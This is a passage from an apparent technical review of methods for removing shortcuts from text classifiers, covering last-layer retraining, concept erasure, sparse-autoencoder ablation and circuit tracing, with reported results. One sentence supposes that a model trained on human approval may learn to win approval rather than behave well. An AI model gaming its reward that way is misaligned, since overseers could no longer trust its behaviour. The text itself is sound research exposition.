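Averaging works best with the probability of each answer, which some services do not provide. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues had to sample 100 answers per question from gpt-3.5-turbo to approximate these probabilities. Estimating the weights also requires the model's probability for every word of the input.

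There is no obvious way to average two essays or two pieces of advice, but the user can still edit the question. In 2023, Weston and Sukhbaatar proposed having a model rewrite a prompt without the user's opinion and then answer the rewritten version. Matton and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method, with all the weight on one neutral edit. This special case needs only one prediction, but the answer will be free of the shortcut only if the edit is neutral. The "unsure" opinion in the maths task shows how easily neutral-looking text can carry a signal.

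## The view that the model should be trained further on better data

Averaging over edited inputs adds computation to every prediction, while further training is done once and changes the model itself. The argument for further training is that a shortcut comes from the training data, so the most direct remedy is to train on data in which the shortcut fails. If a shortcut feature is equally common under both labels, its effect on the best prediction, λ(s), is zero, and training no longer rewards a model for using it. An attribution penalty is also applied during training, but it targets a measurement of the model's behaviour, whereas better data change which behaviour gives the lowest loss.

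People who favour this approach disagree about how much of the network to train. Some retrain a few thousand weights in the last layer, while others want to retrain the whole network.

### Why a small repair may be enough

The case for a small repair is that a biased network has often learned the core features too, but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on photographs of land birds and water birds. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the type of bird. The network's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with plain grey ones. When the background matched in every training image, accuracy was 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. The network had learned to recognise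 the birds even though the background alone was enough to predict the training labels.

The example of paralegals and attorneys shows how changing the weights can then fix the predictions. Suppose the last layer of a classifier receives two features from the rest of the network. The first, c, is the log-odds of "paralegal" given the person's work, and the second, g, is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. With 95% women among the paralegals and 5% among the attorneys, as before, the best score is c + 2.94g. If a man's work makes "paralegal" four times as likely as "attorney", c is 1.39, so his score is −1.55 and the probability of "paralegal" is 17%. On data with as many men as women in each job, the features stay the same but the best weight on g is 0, so his score is 1.39 and the probability rises to 80%.

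### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, starts from a network trained in the usual way. It also needs a small reweighting set with the same number of examples from each group. The researchers built theirs from the validation data, which the network had not seen in training, by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the other groups.

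BERT turns each of these texts into the 768 numbers that it passes to its last layer. The developer discards the old last layer and fits a new one to these numbers with logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, which can remove unneeded features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this with ten random balanced sets and averaged the resulting weights.

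For a task with three labels, this layer has 2,307 of BERT's roughly 110 million adjustable numbers. Fitting it takes minutes once the features are available. Reusing the original training examples works much worse, probably because the network already classifies nearly all of them correctly, including those where the shortcut fails.

The table shows results for BERT on two text datasets. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed, trains the whole model and keeps increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

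| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65.9 / 82.8 | 55.6 / 92.1 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 74.7 / 82.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| Whole model trained on a balanced subset | 68.9 / – | – |
| Whole model trained with Group DRO | 77.7 / 81.4 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

On MultiNLI, where the shortcut feature is a negation word, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points and lowered average accuracy by less than one point. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose more, but average accuracy fell by almost five points. Only about 11% of these comments are toxic, so a classifier fitted to balanced groups probably predicts toxicity too often.

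The main drawback is that every example in the reweighting set needs a group label, so someone has to know the shortcut. A program can look for negation words, but CivilComments requires labels for eight attributes, such as whether a comment mentions Muslims. The smallest group also limits the size of the set. MultiNLI's validation data contain 82,462 sentence pairs, but only 613 of them combine "entailment" with a negation word, so a balanced set of six groups can have at most 3,678 pairs.

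### Variants that need fewer labels

A simpler option is to balance the labels and ignore the groups. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compared this with selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which looks for examples where the shortcut fails. One version of SELF selects held-out texts that the model gets wrong. Another selects those on which the model's predictions differ most from those of a copy saved earlier in training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the texts selected this way often come from the rarer groups. The developer then labels only the selected texts, less than 3% of the held-out data, and adjusts the existing last layer.

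The figures below are worst-group accuracies. LaBonte and colleagues merged the identities in CivilComments into a single feature, which gives four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues used sixteen groups, so the two papers' results on that dataset are not comparable.

| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, equal labels | 69.2% | 61.4% |
| Last layer, no balancing | 64.6% | 57.6% |
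| Last layer, equal labels | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| SELF, wrong predictions | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| SELF, differing predictions | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| Last layer, equal groups | 70.8% | 81.8% |

Balancing the labels did almost as well as balancing the groups on CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare. It made no difference on MultiNLI, whose three labels are already equally common. The version of SELF based on differing predictions came close to full group balancing on both datasets, but LaBonte and colleagues still used a small set of group labels to choose its settings.

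LaBonte and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on 5% of the training data could improve worst-group accuracy by up to 17%, even though that portion was as unbalanced as the rest. They could not explain the improvement. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of small to large groups from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining brought clear gains only when its data were better balanced than the original data. The earlier gains came mostly from balancing the labels. Hill and colleagues also conclude that variants without group labels can probably do no better than retraining on groups of equal size.

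*Automatic feature reweighting*, or AFR, tries to approximate equal groups by giving more weight to examples that the original model predicts badly. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), the weight of a held-out example is

weight ∝ β · exp(−γp),

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, β compensates for how common that label is, and γ sets the strength. In the example above, the model gives "paralegal" a probability of 0.17 for the man and 0.99 for a woman with the same career. With γ = 4, the man's biography counts about 26 times as much as the woman's, which more than makes up for there being 19 times as many women among the paralegals. However, the model may also give a low probability to an example because it is difficult or has the wrong label, and AFR gives these more weight too.

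Whitening requires no information about groups. When a developer fits a last layer with a penalty on large weights, features that vary widely have an advantage. If g varies five times as much as c, it can have the same effect on the score with a fifth of the weight, and so 1/25 of the squared penalty. Whitening rescales the features and removes the correlations between them, so that no direction has this advantage. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues found in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) that whitening raised worst-group accuracy on the bird images by 13.5 points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The method relies on shortcut features varying more than core features, which may not be true of negation words.

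### ShortcutProbe

AFR and SELF choose better examples but do not identify what the model relies on. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for this in texts that have different labels but get the same prediction. If a classifier answers "attorney" for both attorneys and male paralegals, its internal representations of those texts probably share something that leads to this answer and has little to do with the job.

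The method first divides held-out texts with the same label into those with high loss and those with low loss, and keeps the most confident predictions in each half. It then learns a matrix A, whose columns are a small number of directions in the space of the model's features. The projection

Pv = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

keeps only the part of a representation v that lies along these directions. Training adjusts A until the unchanged last layer makes the same predictions from Pv alone, whether those predictions are right or wrong. A second term keeps Pv close to v. Ideally, for the biographies, a single column would capture gender.

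In the second stage, the method retrains the last layer to minimise

loss on the full representations / loss on the projected parts.

The ratio is low if the classifier predicts well from the whole text and badly from the suspected shortcut. It can keep falling after the shortcut has become useless if the classifier starts to associate the feature with the wrong label, so the method could overcorrect. The method could also suppress core content. For example, a male paralegal and an attorney may both have drafted contracts, but drafting contracts is still relevant, though imperfect, evidence for "attorney".

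Most of the evidence for ShortcutProbe is on images. The text results are for BERT on two datasets, where worst-group accuracy rose from 67.0% to 74.3% on MultiNLI and from 58.5% to 79.9% on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose slightly on MultiNLI and fell from 92.2% to 88.5% on CivilComments. Last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on MultiNLI and 76.6% on CivilComments, but Zheng, Ye and Zhang balanced its data by label instead of by group, so it lacked the group information it was designed to use. AFR raised worst-group accuracy to 74.6% on CivilComments but did not help on MultiNLI, where it scored 66.6%.

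The tests of each part's contribution also used images. On chest X-rays, the method still improved worst-group accuracy when random directions replaced the learned ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from the form of the training rather than from finding the shortcut.

### Masks that switch off weights

Retraining the last layer cannot repair a fault in the layers below it. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) modify those layers without training the weights themselves. They attach a score to each weight and train only the scores. If a score falls below a threshold, a mask sets its weight to zero. This method doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights or decide which ones encode the shortcut.

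The training loss gives less weight to an example if a deliberately weak model already labels it correctly. The weak model is either a BERT trained on very few examples (2,000 for natural language inference) or a tiny two-layer BERT. Such models are expected to learn little besides shortcuts, so the examples they get wrong are the most useful for correcting shortcut behaviour.

The best mask for HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut, raised BERT's accuracy on that test from 62.0% to 68.7% but lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.4% to 81.9%. Retraining the weights with the same loss and weak model gave 67.1% on HANS and 81.0% on MNLI. Switching off weights without that loss gave only 64.2% on HANS. The mask hardly helped on a fact-checking test.

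A mask for one shortcut can also make another worse. The same mask lowered accuracy on entailment pairs with a negation word from 78.5% to 75.6%. A different mask, based on a weak model that sees only the hypothesis, raised that accuracy to 79.0% but reached only 64.3% on HANS. A user can store several masks and switch between them, since each takes one bit per weight, or about 11 megabytes for BERT, against about 440 for the full model. Finding a mask is slow, though, and Meissner and colleagues needed 12 passes through the training data.

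### Training the whole model again

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, argue that reweighting and adding examples mainly improve the last layer and leave the shortcut in the representations beneath it. They therefore favour training the whole model differently. Kirichenko and colleagues make much the same observation but use it to justify retraining only the last layer.

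The simplest method is to train on balanced data, but balancing a dataset by deleting examples can discard most of it. The biographies that Matton and colleagues used include only 173 male paralegals, so cutting all four groups to that size would leave 692 of the 22,315 texts. Losing data this way probably explains why training all of BERT on a balanced subset of MultiNLI did worse than retraining only its last layer. Group DRO keeps all the data, and on MultiNLI it beat last-layer retraining by three points.

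Counterfactually augmented training adds edited texts instead of deleting real ones. A developer could add a copy of each biography with the gender changed and the label kept, which would give 44,630 texts with as many men as women in each job. People can also make small edits that change the correct label, so the model has to learn what the edit changed. The first kind of edit, like editing at the time of use, requires the developer to know the shortcut and the editor to catch every sign of it.

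InterpoLL, the method of Korakakis and colleagues, mixes representations instead of editing texts. A tiny BERT first sorts the training examples into those it gets right, called majority examples, and those it gets wrong, called minority examples. During training, each majority example is paired with a random minority example that has the same label. The model then learns from the mixture

z = (1 − λ) · z_majority + λ · z_minority,

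where λ here is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Minority examples themselves stay as they are.

Suppose the representation of a male attorney has a gender feature of 1 and a legal-work feature of 1, while that of a female attorney has −1 and 1. With λ = 0.3, the mixture has a gender feature of 0.4 and a legal-work feature of 1. The shortcut becomes a weaker sign of the label, while the core feature stays as strong as before. Unlike last-layer retraining, training on these mixtures changes every layer, because the errors also adjust the weights that produced the representations.

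The table gives BERT's accuracies. HANS and PAWS are the shifted tests for MNLI and QQP, and the last column is for comments that go against the shortcut.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | CivilComments, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 90.2% | 33.8% | 63.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4% | 72.3% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 69.8% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 89.5% | 52.9% | 69.5% |
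| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 89.8% | 56.9% | 73.9% |

InterpoLL did best on every shifted test and lost less than half a point on MNLI and QQP. Training on MNLI took five hours, compared with four for ordinary training. InterpoLL also worked on larger models, raising accuracy on HANS from 78.9% to 84.5% for T5-3B, which has three billion weights.

The evidence that InterpoLL removes shortcuts from the model's representations is weaker. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a separate program could read the overlap feature from the representations. The score fell only from 2.9 to 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. Several other methods raised the score, one to 4.5, so InterpoLL at least does not make the feature easier to read. Its gains on the shifted tests must come largely from something other than erasing the feature.

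### What would decide between them

How much to retrain depends mainly on whether the network has already learned the core features. A developer can test this by freezing the other layers, fitting a new last layer on balanced examples, and comparing the resulting accuracy with that of a model trained without the shortcut. If the accuracies are close, there is little reason to retrain the other layers. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* makes this kind of measurement on images and text. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, it found features from ordinary training to be about as good as those from specialised methods such as Group DRO.

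With the same BERT model, InterpoLL beat last-layer retraining by 3.3 points on HANS and by about four on CivilComments, so some useful features may have been missing or hard to separate. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the argument for retraining only the last layer assumes that the network learns its features well and independently of each other. If a single feature responds to both gender and legal work, no weight on that feature can keep one and drop the other, although combining it with other features might.

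The core features are most likely to be missing if no training example breaks the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks. When it matched in 99% of the images, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. With easier objects in the bottom half, the method worked even when the digit always matched, as it had with the birds. They did not run this test on text. A language model's general training may already have taught it many core features, but fine-tuning could weaken them.

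Even if the core features are present, the developer needs some examples in which the shortcut fails, though these can be rare. LaBonte and colleagues found that a quarter of the worst-group examples in a balanced set gave, on average, 67% of the possible improvement, although part of this came from balancing the labels. If there are none, as when every woman in the available data is a paralegal and every man an attorney, AFR has no neglected group to give more weight to and InterpoLL has no exceptions to mix in. The developer then has to create exceptions by editing, which requires knowing the shortcut, or rely on an assumption such as the one behind whitening.

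### When the task itself is too hard

Better data may also fail because the model cannot learn the task. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) trained BERT on six artificial tasks, each with one planted shortcut. They applied three common methods that train the whole model and use a second model's predictions to discourage the shortcut. The models largely stopped using the shortcut, but this helped on only some tasks.

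One easy task was to decide which of two lists started with the larger number. On a test without the shortcut, two of the methods raised accuracy from 86.7% to about 95%, while the third lowered it to 79.6%. A much harder task was to decide whether the sum of the first five numbers in either list was divisible by 7, 11 or 13. Accuracy was 50.1% before correction and between 49.9% and 50.2% after it, no better than guessing. On a task that required common sense to work out whom a pronoun referred to, accuracy was 50.3% before correction and at most 52.8% after it.

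In this case, the models had no underlying ability that further training could bring out. All three methods could change every weight, so the failure was not due to a frozen network. In other versions of the tasks, where the data contained a second shortcut, the methods shifted the models towards that one instead. Current models are far more capable than BERT and handle such pronouns easily, but the same problem can arise with any task that is too hard for the model. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that correcting shortcuts can work if the model can learn the underlying task, and that otherwise the model needs a better way of learning.

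## The view that the shortcut should be located inside the network and removed

Further training can do little to correct a shortcut that never fails in the data. If every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier that relies on gender makes the same predictions on the training data as one that relies on the person's work, so training on the labels doesn't favour either one. But the two classifiers compute those predictions differently, so a developer who can find the part of the network that responds to gender can remove it without any male nurses in the data.

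*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why training data that fail to distinguish a shortcut from the intended behaviour may be common. The texts for different labels may come from different sources, in which case any trace of the source predicts the label. And when developers train a model on human approval, winning approval and behaving well may predict the reward equally well.

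This approach works only if the network keeps the shortcut separate enough from the core content that the shortcut can be removed without taking the core content with it, and if the developer identifies the right part to remove. Some researchers look for a direction in the network's representations. Others look for an interpretable feature or a few attention heads, the components that pass information between words.

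### Erasing a direction

BERT represents a text as a point in a 768-dimensional space. If men's and women's biographies differ along some direction in this space, a developer can project the points so that they no longer vary along that direction.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with a method called iterative nullspace projection. They first train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from the representation. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction w. If w has length 1, then

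x′ = x − (w · x)w

removes from the representation x everything that this probe used. Gender may also show along other directions, so they train a new probe on the changed representations, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing.

Suppose a representation has only two features. The work feature is 1 for a paralegal's work and −1 for an attorney's, and the gender feature is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. As in the earlier example, the two jobs are equally common, and women make up 95% of the paralegals and 5% of the attorneys. The last column of the table is for LEACE, a later method.

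| Group | Share of the data | Original (work, gender) | Gender feature set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female paralegals | 47.5% | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Male paralegals | 2.5% | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.9, 0) |
| Female attorneys | 2.5% | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.9, 0) |
| Male attorneys | 47.5% | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |

If the first probe has the weights (0, 1), the projection sets the gender feature to zero and leaves the work feature alone, which is the ideal correction. But a second probe can still predict gender from the work feature with 95% accuracy, because most paralegals in the data are women. Removing that direction as well sets both features to zero for everyone, so the classifier can no longer tell the jobs apart. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train each probe on people from a single occupation. Among paralegals, the work feature is always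 1, so a probe cannot use it to predict gender.

A test of the method used biographies from 28 occupations, with 300 probes for BERT and the last layer retrained afterwards. For each occupation, bias was the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified it for men and for women. With BERT, the typical gap fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. For a classifier based only on which words occur, the gap fell from 20.3 to 12.4 points and accuracy rose slightly.

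The method removes only what a linear probe can detect. In a test on vectors for single words, it reduced a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. This matters little if only a linear layer follows the erasure, but later nonlinear layers might recover the gender.

### Erasure in a single step

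*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with one formula. It rests on a proof that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when men and women have the same average representation. In the example, the average is (0.9, 1) for women and (−0.9, −1) for men. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average over everyone. W is the whitening step from the previous section, P keeps only the part that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. In the example, work and gender have a correlation of 0.9, so the formula turns (work, gender) into (work − 0.9 × gender, 0). The new average for women is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0, and the average for men is also 0.

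One step of this kind does much less damage than repeated projections. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's representations, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left some of the information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for gender in word vectors, where a single projection along the difference between the averages worked about as well as 35 rounds of probes.

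Because each edit is small, a developer can apply LEACE at every layer of a language model. The edits must be fitted in order from the first layer to the last, since each one changes what the later layers receive. When *LEACE* tested this on models with up to 30 billion weights, erasing part-of-speech information made the models much worse at predicting text, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Some developers steer language models by removing a direction while the model runs, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE for standardised representations.

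On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gender gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the occupation classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 15.8 points. The example suggests this happened because LEACE equalises the averages over the whole dataset but not within each occupation. After LEACE, female paralegals in the example are at 0.1 and male paralegals at 1.9, so gender is still easy to read among people with the same job.

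The last column of the table also shows a loss of core content. Female paralegals and male attorneys were 2 apart on the work feature and are now 0.2 apart, so a little noise would be enough to confuse the two largest groups. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if the task label and the unwanted attribute are correlated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear probes both in the whole dataset and within each label without also removing all linear information about the task.

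A developer correcting a shortcut should usually hide the attribute within each label. The classifier should learn nothing from gender beyond what the person's work already shows, but it does no harm if someone can guess a paralegal's gender from the job. A version of LEACE developed for this purpose would set the gender feature to zero in the example. In tests on images, including X-rays where a chest tube often accompanies a diagnosis of collapsed lung, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. The tubes were about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as they were with ordinary LEACE.

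### The objection that probes pick up core features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe's direction does not reliably show where a network represents a concept. A probe for gender may use a feature for work because the two are correlated. They prove that this can happen even when the gender feature alone predicts gender perfectly. Training tends to choose the dividing line with the widest margin, and putting some weight on the work feature can widen the margin for the examples closest to the line.

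Suppose the probe has the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A woman and a man both have a work feature of 0.5, which points moderately towards "paralegal". The projection moves the woman from (0.5, 1) to (−0.16, 0.12) and the man from (0.5, −1) to (0.8, −0.6). Before the erasure, a classifier that uses only the work feature would have called both of them paralegals. Afterwards, it calls the woman an attorney and the man a paralegal, so its output now depends on gender.

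To test for such damage, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that did not use the shortcut, so a good erasure method would leave them unchanged. For MultiNLI, they trained RoBERTa to recognise contradictions using only examples with the same value for the negation feature. They then used iterative projection to erase negation. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

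Stopping early was not a reliable remedy. In an artificial task where the shortcut agreed with the label 80% of the time, the classifier already depended more on the shortcut when its accuracy began to drop than it had at the start. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method by applying it to a classifier without the shortcut and checking whether the shortcut appears. LEACE would fail this test in the two-feature example, because it moves female and male paralegals with the same work feature to different places.

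*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) offers a partial solution with an erasure method that keeps the covariance between the representations and the correct label. On the biographies, this method tends to preserve worst-group accuracy better than earlier methods when gender and occupation are strongly correlated.

Training probes or equalising averages within one occupation also helps, but both methods need men and women in that occupation. If all paralegals are women and all attorneys are men, the only points in the example are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a probe cannot learn from the labels which feature is gender. It could learn gender from other texts, where gender is unrelated to the job, but the developer would have to know that gender is the shortcut. Linear erasure therefore only partly avoids the need for exceptions to the shortcut, such as male paralegals.

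### Sparse autoencoders

Another way to find directions is to learn them without labels and let people work out afterwards what they mean. Single units in a network are poor candidates because they are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each internal vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

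Each v is a direction from the dictionary, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature in the current text. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part that the dictionary does not reproduce. Training keeps ε small and most strengths at zero. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in a pattern that people can recognise.

For instance, the vector for one word in a nurse's biography might be 3 times a "female pronoun" feature plus 1.5 times a "hospital" feature, plus a small remainder. Setting the 3 to zero would remove the pronoun feature and leave the hospital feature. The autoencoder learns from ordinary text, so nobody has to label gender or occupation.

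Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and gave them 64 features for every number in the original vector. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that the remainder ε accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the vectors. Nobody can interpret this remainder, so part of a shortcut could remain there undetected. Training the autoencoders also takes a lot of computation, though only once for each model.

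### SHIFT step by step

SHIFT, short for "sparse human-interpretable feature trimming", uses these features to correct a classifier. Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT on the extreme case from the start of this section. They trained a classifier, Pythia-70M with a new last layer, on biographies of male professors and female nurses, then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

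The first step is to find the features that matter most for the classifier's predictions. The effect of a feature with strength f is

effect = loss with f set to 0 − ordinary loss.

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect from gradients, averaged over ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. This produced a list of 67 features.

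Next, a reviewer reads the passages that most strongly activate each feature on the list and the words that the feature makes the model more likely to predict. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the occupation of the biography's subject. One of the 55 promoted words associated with women in women's biographies.

The developer then ablates the irrelevant features and can finish by retraining the last layer on the original biased data. This retraining would normally bring the shortcut back, as it might with FIND, but the developer hopes that so little information about gender remains that the last layer has to rely on information about the person's work.

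The table shows accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. The concept bottleneck is a competing method in which the classifier receives only a text's similarity to each concept in a list.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 / 24.4 | 67.7 / 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 / 24.4 | 67.3 / 18.0 |
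| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.2 / 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 76.0 / 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1 / 89.0 | 95.0 / 92.9 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 / 62.9 | 80.8 / 56.7 |
| Single units chosen with balanced data | 75.5 / 41.5 | 65.1 / 5.6 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 91.9 | 95.0 / 93.1 |

For Pythia-70M, ablation alone raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% and worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%. The share of predictions that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no connection. Retraining then brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT used no examples of male nurses or female professors. Ablating random features had no effect, so the improvement depended on which features were ablated.

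The results also support the use of an autoencoder. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the individual units well enough to judge them. Even when they used balanced data to pick the units most responsible for the shortcut, ablating those units helped much less, because the same units also helped to recognise the occupation.

Ablation alone worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, where human judges rejected 43 of 46 features. Ablating those features removed most of the connection with gender but also damaged the classifier, which did considerably worse than the concept bottleneck. Retraining repaired the damage and raised worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 92.9%. The result therefore holds for a model about thirty times as large, though only for two occupations.

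*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested similar ablations on Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion weights. Ablating selected features reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions, and the model could still recognise which demographic group a name suggested. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked for stereotypes about professions, but choosing them by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education. A developer therefore cannot assume that a selection method that worked for one shortcut will work for another.

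### Simpler methods on the same data

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that separating nurses from professors is too easy a test. Of the 55 features that SHIFT ablates in Pythia-70M, ten come from the model's first representation of each word, before any layer has taken context into account. The post reports that ablating only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from suppressing particular words, such as pronouns.

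Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the texts works too. In the post, a classifier trained on the same biased biographies without these words, using representations from an early layer of Pythia-70M, reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy. This was about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was only 86.5%.

SHIFT can still be useful because it lets people discover the shortcut from a list of features, while someone who deletes gendered words must already know that the shortcut is gender. Deletion also worked less well in the original study of 28 occupations, where the cleaned biographies still contained many signs of gender. But the comparison shows that the experiment gives little evidence about shortcuts that depend on meaning or context, such as a user's opinion in a long conversation. The post mentions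 promising results for similar methods on harder datasets, and researchers have turned SHIFT into a benchmark score for autoencoders.

### Tracing actor names through GPT-2

SHIFT needs an autoencoder for every part of the model that a developer wants to inspect. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead work directly with the model's own components. They planted a shortcut in film reviews and traced it through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

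The researchers cut the reviews to two sentences and replaced some of the actors' names in the training data. In one version, Tom Hanks appeared in positive reviews and Nicolas Cage in negative ones. The planted names occurred in only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. Each test review came in three versions: with its original actor, the "good" actor and the "bad" one.

To measure the shortcut, they defined the anti-correlated accuracy change:

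ACAC is the average of two drops in accuracy, one on positive reviews when the original names are replaced with the "bad" name, and one on negative reviews when they are replaced with the "good" name.

The measure is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when a misleading name replaces the original. Over four training runs, the "bad" name reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%, and the "good" name reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%. The measure is ½ (29.8 + 36.5) = 33.1 points. It would be about 0 if the model ignored the planted names, however well the model judged reviews. Because it is an average, it doesn't show when one name has a large effect and the other a small one.

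Even when the shortcut was weak, with the names occurring in 0.1% of the training reviews and matching the label only 80% of the time, misleading names lowered performance by about 4 points. When the names occurred in 1% of the reviews and always matched the label, the model misclassified almost every review with a misleading name.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible for the shortcut. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and on a copy with a neutral name of the same length. They copied the output of one component from the neutral run into the original run and measured the change in the score for "positive" relative to "negative". A large change means the component passes on the effect of the name.

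Most of the direct effect went through a few attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers. Attention heads copy information from some words of the text to others. Here, the first layer seems to look up what the model has learned about the name, and the late heads then copy this to the position where the model predicts the label. In effect, these heads select a label using only the name in the review.

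Copying only this path from a run with the planted name into a run with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the planted name's harmful effect on positive reviews and 69% of its helpful effect on negative ones. The rest of the shortcut must use other routes through the network.

### Finding and ablating the heads

The same analysis led to a way of scoring words, called head-based token attribution. It first selects the heads whose outputs strongly favour one label. The score of a word is then

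score = sum over these heads of (attention to the word × the label signal that the head would copy from it).

If one head gives "Cage" 60% of its attention and would copy a signal of 2 towards "negative", that head adds 1.2 to the word's score. The method needs one run of the model and no gradients. It separated planted names from neutral ones better than integrated gradients did, and about as well as LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the text. Its scores for the two kinds of names were further apart than LIME's, which makes a threshold easier to choose.

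The scores can mislead when the model gathers information from a whole sentence at its final full stop, because the full stop then gets the score that belongs to the earlier words. This is a bigger problem for shortcuts that depend on how words combine than for those that depend on single names.

Eshuijs and colleagues then ablated the selected heads in one of the models. The table shows accuracy before and after.

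| Reviews | Original name | Misleading name | Matching name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 82.5% → 82.2% | 62.9% → 81.4% | 97.7% → 89.4% |
| Negative | 72.5% → 73.1% | 31.6% → 61.8% | 88.7% → 74.8% |

The drop in accuracy caused by misleading names shrank from about 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Accuracy with matching names also fell, as expected.

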